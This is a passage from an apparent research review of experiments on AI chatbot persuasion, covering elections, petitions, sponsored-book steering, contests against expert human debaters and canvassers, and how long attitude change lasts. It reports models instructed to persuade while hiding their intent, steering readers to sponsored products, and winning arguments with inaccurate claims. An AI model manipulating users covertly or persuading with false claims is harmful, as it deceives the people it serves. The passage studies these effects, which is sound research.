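The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard chatbot, which only 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland talked to. The other participants talked to versions with different instructions.

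Halving the gaps gives effects of about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.4 in the United States, compared with 9.4 for policy issues in the UK chatbot experiments. The American effect is smaller partly because half of the conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, where the gap was roughly 2 points, compared with 3.8 in conversations about policy. Americans' already firm opinions of Trump probably explain most of the remaining difference.

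People's views moved much further on a ballot question. Lin and colleagues tested 501 people in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, and included a control chatbot for those with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of legalisation ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in the control group (6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive (2.3 to 8.9). Each group had only about 50 opponents, so the 14.8-point estimate could be far off. But the pattern matches the field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, in which campaigns changed votes on ballot measures but hardly any in general elections.

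### Winning over opponents and turning out supporters

In the American experiment, the chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among the other candidate's supporters, but raised the stated likelihood of voting mostly among their own candidate's supporters. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The equivalent gap among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Most participants had already rated their likelihood at 100, the maximum. Among the rest, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 points for Harris supporters.

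The evidence that chatbots can increase turnout is weaker in the other two countries. In Canada, neither side's supporters became significantly more likely to vote. In Poland, the likelihood of voting rose by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters (1.0 to 7.8) and changed by −2.0 points among Nawrocki's (−6.1 to 2.0).

Nobody checked whether any of these people voted. Some of the change in preference lasted more than a month, but this was also measured by survey. A referee in *Nature*'s peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), noted that the study did not measure real behaviour and warned that turning 2 or 3 points on a scale into claims about election outcomes could be an overreach.

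In the PsyPost article *AI can change political opinions*, Petrova (2025) writes that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. But none of the experiments by Lin and colleagues included an advertisement, so the comparison depends on other teams' results. Half the American gap in stated votes is 1.1 points for Trump and 1.5 for Harris, compared with the non-significant 0.7 points that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for presidential advertisements. The chatbots may be about twice as persuasive as an advertisement, but by the Yale team's figures a conversation costs at least 48 times as much as one view of an advertisement.

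### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

The chatbots' persuasiveness depended heavily on facts. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Removing personalization in Poland reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the small gains from personalization in other experiments.

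The team checked the chatbots' claims with an internet-connected model from Perplexity, which scored each message from 0 to 100 for accuracy. In all three countries, the chatbot for the right-wing candidate scored lower, by 22.5 points in the United States, 6.3 in Poland and 2.9 in Canada, where scores averaged about 80. Twelve other models, asked to write an opening reply to 400 of the American participants, were also less accurate when they argued for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two commentators, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who are troubled that models spread uneven inaccuracies even when instructed to be truthful.

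The checker also marked messages down for being one-sided, so the scores don't show what share of claims were false. It gave 0 to both a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's transparency, largely for bias. It gave 25 to the false claim that Harris still supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan.

Lin and colleagues tested the checker on 207 news links. Its ratings correlated with those of individual professional fact-checkers at 0.69, slightly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other (0.62). But praise for a politician's character is harder to check than a news story. A politically balanced group of 801 people also judged 80 of the checker's verdicts on the American messages and agreed with them only mildly on average (4.4 on a six-point scale). The partisan difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

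### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing this aim. The petitions covered causes from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. The conversations took about seven minutes. A random fifth of participants, the control group, talked to a model about something unrelated, such as recycling.

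A petition signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form. In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, used newer models, new instructions and some new causes, and the increase was 19.7 points.

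The effects were smaller when acting cost money or effort. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their own bonus, or 4.9% of it. They also clicked 2.3 more times in a dull task that raised money with up to 100 clicks, but without the petition on child poverty this difference was no longer significant. Keeping a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity cost them nothing, and there the effect was 11.3 percentage points. (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes another test with real donations, in which AI competed against human persuaders.)

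Some of the effect on signatures may come simply from people being asked to sign. The control group's chatbot never mentioned the petition, and no group got the same request from a person or in a short message. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments, including ones with doorstep canvassing, and found that their own effects were similar or larger, though they acknowledge that those experiments vary widely.

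### Why better arguments did not bring more signatures

The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions, giving 15 versions of the persuasive conversation. Across these versions, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05, practically zero, between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

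These correlations are between versions of the chatbot. They mean that ranking the versions by how much they changed opinions gave no useful indication of which would bring in the most signatures. A person who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it.

The first experiment compared fifteen versions and the second eight, which are too few to measure a correlation well. By the standard formula, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so at least one strategy barely changed opinions but still raised signing by at least 16 points.

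The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to present facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, this strategy changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a version of the model that could use every strategy raised it by 23.7.

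The likely explanation is that changes in opinion and in signing come from different people. In exploratory analyses, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among those who did. For example, if 50 of 100 people support a petition, one chatbot might move each of the 50 non-supporters up by 10 points without getting any of them to sign. Another might change nobody's opinion but get 15 of the supporters to sign. An opinion survey would show an average effect of 5 points for the first chatbot and none for the second, although only the second collected any signatures. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the American election between winning over opponents and turning out supporters.

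Stated intentions may not be a reliable substitute for actions either. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI matched humans at changing people's behaviour but was worse at changing their stated intentions.

### Steering readers to sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested persuasion on a choice about which most people have no settled opinion. Two of them had worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to browse a real catalogue and pick one book to receive. Without telling participants, they chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored and promoted these in one of five ways.

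| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

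People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so placement in the search results had no clear effect. Switching from search to a chatbot also made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade caused the large increase, which was similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said afterwards that they had sensed any bias. On average, about 80% of the books they then named as sponsored actually were. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Hiding the intent made the bias harder to detect, but it also reduced sponsored choices by about a third.

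The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. This may matter for the election experiments, because accounts differ on what participants knew. Nature Asia reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the team told American participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions only afterwards. If voters respond to a warning as readers did, the experiments' results would have been much the same whether or not participants knew, though people may be more guarded about a president than about a free book.

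Participants could also swap their book for $1, and about two thirds did. The share who kept it did not differ significantly between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction, since people who had been steered valued their book as much as the others did. But with about 400 people per group, a difference of less than 9 percentage points would often go undetected. Most people may also have cared little which book they got, which would make them easy to steer. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group.

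### From an attitude estimate to a forecast of behaviour

A chatbot's effect on opinions is a fairly good predictor of its effect on other survey answers, such as how people say they will vote. In all three elections, each point of difference on the candidate preference scale came with a difference of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points in stated votes.

Actions are harder to predict because they can increase in two ways:

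extra people who act = new supporters × share of supporters who now act + existing supporters × increase in the share who act

Suppose 50% of people support a cause and 20% of those supporters would sign a petition for it. A chatbot raises support to 55% and the share of supporters who sign to 40%. The new supporters add 2 percentage points of signatures (5% × 40%), and the existing supporters add 10 (50% × the 20-point rise in signing). A forecaster who saw only the rise in support and assumed 20% of supporters would still sign would predict an increase of 1 point instead of 12.

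For a presidential vote, an attitude estimate is more likely to be too high. Most people who answer election surveys already say they are certain to vote, so there are few existing supporters left to mobilise. Other messages and party loyalty can also pull new supporters back in the weeks before they vote. Attitude estimates will therefore tend to be too low for easy actions that many people approve of but have not got round to, and too high for votes in well-known contests.

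Attitude experiments are also a poor guide to which chatbot a campaign or a regulator should worry about most. The model or prompt that changes opinions most may do so by supplying information, but supplying information did not produce the most signatures. An attitude scale would also be of little use for forecasting the results of the book experiment, because participants had no opinion about most of the books beforehand.

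Researchers could measure a chatbot's effect on turnout because American public records show who voted, though not for whom. They could randomly assign people to a chatbot that urges them to vote or to one that discusses something else, then look them up after the election. If 60% of the control group voted, detecting an increase of 1 percentage point would take about 38,000 people per group, or fewer if the researchers also used records of past turnout. The total of 76,000 people is about the size of the UK chatbot experiments. At the Yale team's price of $2.39 per conversation on Prolific, the conversations would cost around $180,000.

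## AI against human persuaders, from crowd workers to world champion debaters

Campaigns and charities already employ professional persuaders. Comparing a chatbot with no persuasion at all doesn't show whether it would outperform those staff. Until 2026, studies comparing AI with human persuaders had conflicting results, and on average the two were about equally persuasive.

### A draw on average

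Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled the comparisons available by May 2025 in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between a model and human persuaders. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.5 pp (interval about −1.2 to 2.3 pp).

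This does not rule out a large lead for AI, as it would if all 12 comparisons had measured the same thing. The researchers estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences and the rest is chance. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote the messages in five of the comparisons. Two others came from the Yale experiments, where the human side was a video. Two of the GPT-3 comparisons measured only how effective readers thought the messages were, not whether the messages persuaded anyone.

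The researchers tested whether the model, format and subject explained why AI did better in some studies than in others. None was significant on its own, but together they explained 82% of the differences between studies. In this joint analysis, AI did 0.49 standard deviations better in conversations than with fixed messages. The researchers warn that the analysis could fit well by chance, because it estimates six numbers from only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The separate analysis of format counts four comparisons as conversations, but the paper's table lists five.

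### Paying people to win

Most human persuaders in the early studies had little reason to try hard, but those in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) earned rewards when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for. In this preregistered experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

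Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). The gap was 3.5 points when the answer argued for was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did.

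DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, did less well in a follow-up. Its overall lead of 3.2 points over humans was not statistically significant, though it did beat them by 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, which makes the comparison weaker.

The models' lead also shrank during the quiz, while the human persuaders held steady. Claude started about 13 points ahead on the first question and lost about 1 point per question, so its lead was about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. Most of the decline came from questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5%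 of the time, down from 72.6%). Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no such difference. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people learn to distrust a model that misleads them, which an experiment with a single conversation can't detect.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, pitting Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model by Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who was who, and Llama won 51.2% of the time, probably 256 of 500 verdicts. Even if the verdicts were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%, so this was another draw. Llama ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters thought it clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing and no better at using evidence. However, the raters were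 onlookers judging who won, which is different from changing their own minds, although their views did tend to move toward the side they had picked.

### The 2026 contests

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, report a much larger test, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants in four preregistered studies. The first three measured participants' opinions of British policies before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

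Across these studies, six models argued for the AI side, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Their instructions told them to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the UK chatbot experiments. They faced four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
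| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

In every row, the last two columns add up to AI's persuasive effect, about 12.9 pp. AI was therefore about 2.7 times as persuasive as laypeople and 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters.

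The laypeople were Prolific workers who roughly mirrored the UK population, and the best tenth of them got a £10 bonus. To find talented persuaders, the researchers first ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

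In every group except the laypeople, persuaders also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000, which went to the top four in each group. Tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus for each conversation, which averaged over £8 and depended on how close their effect came to the AI's.

AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was much larger among participants who started out relatively opposed to the position (8.7 pp) than among those relatively favourable to it (3.7 pp), so the averages in the table depend on the choice of issues and participants. In the first two studies, slightly more people dropped out after talking to a human than after talking to AI. AI still led under the researchers' least favourable assumptions about how this could have distorted the results.

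A few exceptional people could have matched the AI even though human persuaders did worse on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, and the highest estimate was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's average in those studies. But the laypeople held only about eight conversations each and the debaters about 18, too few to measure one person's ability well. The researchers' method deals with this by pulling each estimate toward the group average, which also makes outstanding persuaders look more ordinary.

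Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI. Someone who writes more persuasively than the AI may exist, but the data give no sign of such a person. They give weaker support to the researchers' more precise claim that fewer than one in a thousand new persuaders from any of these groups would beat the AI. That claim assumes that ability follows a bell curve, and the data on elite debaters were too noisy to show how much they varied, so the researchers used a figure from the other groups.

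### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. They got two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

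Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5). AI's effect was still 4.1 pp larger (2.5 to 5.7).

In the first study, the debaters had trailed the AI they faced by 6.0 pp, so the gap shrank by 1.9 points to this 4.1. The debaters' improvement accounts for about 1.0 point of that, and the rest apparently comes from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. The 4.6 in the table is not comparable with the 4.1 because it measures the debaters against the AI's average over three studies.

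The coaching lasted only eight hours, and most of the debaters' training had rewarded other things, such as impressing judges. Before the coaching, nobody had told any of the human persuaders how much they changed people's views. The AI was better prepared in this respect because its instructions came from experiments with tens of thousands of participants similar to those it now had to persuade.

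### Slowing the AI down

Before the coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. For the second study, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly the speed and length of a debater's replies.

The delay was easy to impose, but models don't reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers got around this by resetting the requested length every day:

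requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through, the formula gives a target of (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, to offset the longer messages in the first half. The slowed AI ultimately averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

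When leading AI models had the same time and space as the coached champion debaters, the two were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI was 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5) more persuasive than with them, so its whole advantage over the debaters came from writing more and faster.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think writing more and faster makes AI more persuasive because it can fit in more fact-checkable claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker on a 100-point scale and said they had learned less by the same margin. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but those ratings fell only about half as much.

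The researchers then plotted persuasive effect against the logarithm of the average number of claims for 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. A straight line fits with an R² of 0.89, so differences in claims account for 89% of the variation between the 13 averages. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few points (by the standard formula, the interval for R² runs from about 0.67 to 0.97), but the fit doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion.

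The conditions with more claims also had more words and faster replies, and any of these could have produced the same trend. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims had the stronger association, which gives some support to claims as the explanation. However, they did not randomise the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. They did randomise whether the AI was slowed down, but slowing it also reduced the number of claims and words.

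The paper also reports an R² of 0.89 among the human persuaders alone, which would be better evidence because it excludes differences between people and machines. But these two studies had only four groups of human persuaders: laypeople, tournament winners, debaters and coached debaters. The groups also differ in pay, practice and talent, and with four data points, an R² of 0.89 narrowly misses statistical significance.

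Each data point behind the R² of 0.89 averages hundreds of conversations, which removes nearly all the variation between people. The R² therefore doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why individual people changed their minds.

The debaters' numbers do not fit the theory very well either. If 1.6 more claims per conversation was an increase of 54%, they went from about 3 claims to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. If persuasion rose linearly with the number of claims between the coached debaters and the unrestricted AI, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 1.9 pp, just outside the interval. So the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or did other things well.

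Still, the number of claims probably matters, because a randomly assigned instruction to focus on facts made chatbots more persuasive in the UK experiments. The evidence is weaker for the main rival explanation, that AI persuades by expressing strong conviction. Liu and colleagues had tentatively linked Claude's advantage in the quiz to its use of words like "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 contests, however, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

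Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims (an R² of 0.75) predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

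### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth study, with 2,888 participants, measured donations instead of opinions. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what individual donations achieve. They did not reuse the information-first instructions, perhaps because a similar strategy had produced the fewest signatures in one of the petition experiments. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points (16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6).

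The gap of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1), or 14.7 pence out of a possible £1, is more reliable than the ratio of about three to one that made the headlines. The ratio would be over ten if the canvassers' true effect was near the bottom of its interval, and about two if it was near the top. Most of the gap came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and because nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most about 6 of the 14.7 pence.

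Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to helping people plan their donation. These ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked, since people who have just given away their bonus may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The figures support this objection. A canvasser paid £140 an hour earned about £23 in ten minutes and raised an extra 7p. In their real work for the charity, the firm's canvassers had raised an average of £36.50 per donor. Persuading people to give that much of their own money is a different task from persuading them to donate part of a bonus they received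 minutes ago, and the experiment didn't test whether AIs or canvassers are better at the former.

### Is this superhuman persuasion?

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the contests in the newsletter *Import AI 462* under the heading "Superpersuasion" and called the results "definitive". That is close to right for typed conversations between strangers, because AI's lead over every group was several times its margin of error, the human persuaders had money and time to prepare, and the debaters chose the subjects.

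But the rules favoured the faster writer. The researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Both rules were reasonable, but a real campaigner who argues about the same ten issues all day would have good paragraphs ready to paste. Since the AI lost its lead when it had to write at the debaters' speed, faster humans might close some of the gap.

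Speech would change the contest even more. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at about 150. A talking AI couldn't go much faster than that and still be understood, so neither side would have a large advantage in speed. If speed made the difference, a spoken contest could turn out more like the one with the slowed AI, which ended in a tie. This is a guess, because voice and presence may help or hurt either side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so showing their faces may not help humans much.

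The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that the AI and the debaters both lacked, and the contests are no evidence that AI would beat someone who has that trust. The contests did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Participants had agreed to take part for about £12 an hour, so neither side had to win their attention. When the team asked participants again five to ten months later, AI's lead was much smaller, at 1.5 pp.

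Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, mass persuasion and creating new ideologies. By that definition, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional, well short of "genuinely superhuman". The main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have had little visible effect in the world so far, and Linch trusts that evidence more than experiments.

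That impression is weak evidence about ability. Few people may have tried to use AI this way, successful attempts may go unnoticed, and a persuader can be very good without having an audience. But Linch is right that the contests cover a small part of what persuaders do. It is accurate to say that AI did better than experts at typed arguments with strangers, but calling this "superhuman persuasion" without those qualifications goes beyond what anyone has tested.

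### A large lead with small gains from size

AI's 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters is compatible with the finding that larger models are only a little more persuasive than smaller ones, because little of the lead seems to depend on using the very largest model. In the UK chatbot experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 pp. At that rate, a model trained with about 800 times less computation would still tie with the debaters, though the rate comes from other experiments and may not hold for models that much smaller.

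The results with the slowed AI suggest that much of the advantage over humans comes from producing a lot of relevant text at once, which small models can also do. Comparing a large model with a small one therefore measures only what size adds, such as better arguments or fewer irrelevant ones, and that seems to be modest.

Future models also can't extend their lead over humans much by writing faster, because people already read more slowly than the AI writes. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word messages takes over a minute to read.

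This also helps explain why so many earlier studies found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Anthropic's study and the 24-model experiment compared single texts of limited length, and GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage of its debates, so the models had little chance to use their speed. DeepSeek's result in the quiz fits this explanation less well, because the model wrote more than its human rivals and still had no significant overall lead.

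Models could still become more persuasive by arguing better, which may depend more on post-training than on size. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in the UK chatbot experiments, training models specifically to persuade mattered more than making them bigger.

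## How long the attitude change lasts

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers measured people's opinions within minutes of trying to change them. A campaign needs the change to last until people vote, which may be months away. A few teams have surveyed people again later to see how much of the change remained. The usual measure is retention, the later persuasive effect divided by the immediate one. If a chatbot moves people 10 points and they are still 4 points above the control group a month later, retention is 40%.

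### The follow-ups compared

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contests between AI and expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the conversations with laypeople and debaters and 5 months after those with canvassers. They had not preregistered this survey, so they had not committed to a date or to publishing the result. They reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original studies, which left less room to pick a flattering analysis.

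The shortest and smallest study is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings.

The table converts all opinions to a scale from 0 to 100. A dash marks a missing figure.

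| Follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect (95% interval) | Delay | Retention | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements, chatbot arguing for leniency | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2 weeks | 100% | 89% |
| UK chatbot experiments, GPT-4o | About 10 | About 4 | 1 month | 36% and 42% | – |
| Yale study, chatbot | 9.1 | 5.2 (3.6 to 6.7) | 5 weeks | 57% | 66% |
| Yale study, video | 8.7 | 4.9 (3.0 to 6.8) | 5 weeks | 56% | 66% |
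| American election, gap between opposing chatbots | 2.9 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.4) | Over a month | About a third | – |
| Conspiracy dialogues | 16.8 and 12.3 | – | 2 months | No fading reported | – |
| Expert contests, AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 5 to 10 months | 14% | 69% |
| Expert contests, human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5 to 10 months | 5% | 69% |

The two figures for the UK experiments come from participants' first and second conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that both effects were still clearly above zero.

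A single percentage understates the uncertainty about retention. For AI in the expert contests, dividing the ends of the interval by the immediate effect gives a range of 3% to 26%. Retention also depends on the measure. In the Yale study, Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the effect on their index of three immigration questions remained after five weeks. But they reported that the increase in the share of people who supported lower college fees fell from about 13 percentage points immediately to 5 later, which is 38% retention, although calculating from the paper's tables gives 45%. Part of the difference between the two measures may come from people who had only just moved into agreement, since after a small shift back they no longer count as supporters.

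*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, gives the figure of roughly one third for the American election experiment. A direct comparison of the two groups is much noisier. The gap in stated votes for Harris was 3.1 percentage points right after the conversations and 3.0 (0.4 to 5.5) at the follow-up, while the gap for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). Too few people probably returned to measure either effect well, so these figures are weak evidence that the first lasted in full and the second disappeared.

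Lin and colleagues got a more precise estimate by measuring how much the conversation changed people's immediate answers, then how strongly those answers predicted the later ones among people who had started from the same position. Multiplying the two gives the 0.8 points in the table. This estimate covers only the people who returned, so it isn't exactly a third of 2.9. The method also assumes that changes caused by a chatbot last as long as changes with other causes.

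People who don't return for a follow-up may have lost both their interest in the subject and their new opinion, so leaving them out can overstate how long the change lasts. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original preference, and the estimate fell only from 0.8 to 0.7 points. A similarly pessimistic assumption would lower retention from 57% to about 37% in the Yale study, and from 14% to about 10% for AI in the expert contests. In the contests, people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

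Claude and the canvassers had both raised donations for Save the Children. About four and a half months later, participants got a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it away, but neither group gave detectably more than the control group. Claude's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0), so as much as a third of it could have remained undetected. The fading may not matter to a charity or a petition's organizers, because they keep the original donation or signature.

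### Did the moral judgements really strengthen?

The shift in moral judgements that Teng and colleagues measured held steady over two weeks, although they report that it grew. When the chatbot argued for leniency towards acts that participants had rated as fairly immoral, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.81. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, and ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that decline leaves a shift of 0.47 points on both occasions.

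Even that may be too generous. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. As with the strong believers in conspiracy theories, some of the high ratings would probably have fallen without any persuasion. Such a drop, called regression to the mean, doesn't wear off, so it looks like lasting persuasion. The neutral conversations can't correct for it because they covered acts that had not been selected for high ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the follow-up included 47 people, and a larger study would be needed to be sure.

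The chatbot also had a small immediate effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but overall this effect was no longer detectable after two weeks.

### A fast loss and a slow tail

The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion every month. The average of the two UK figures is 39% after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, then

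retention after t months = 0.39^t

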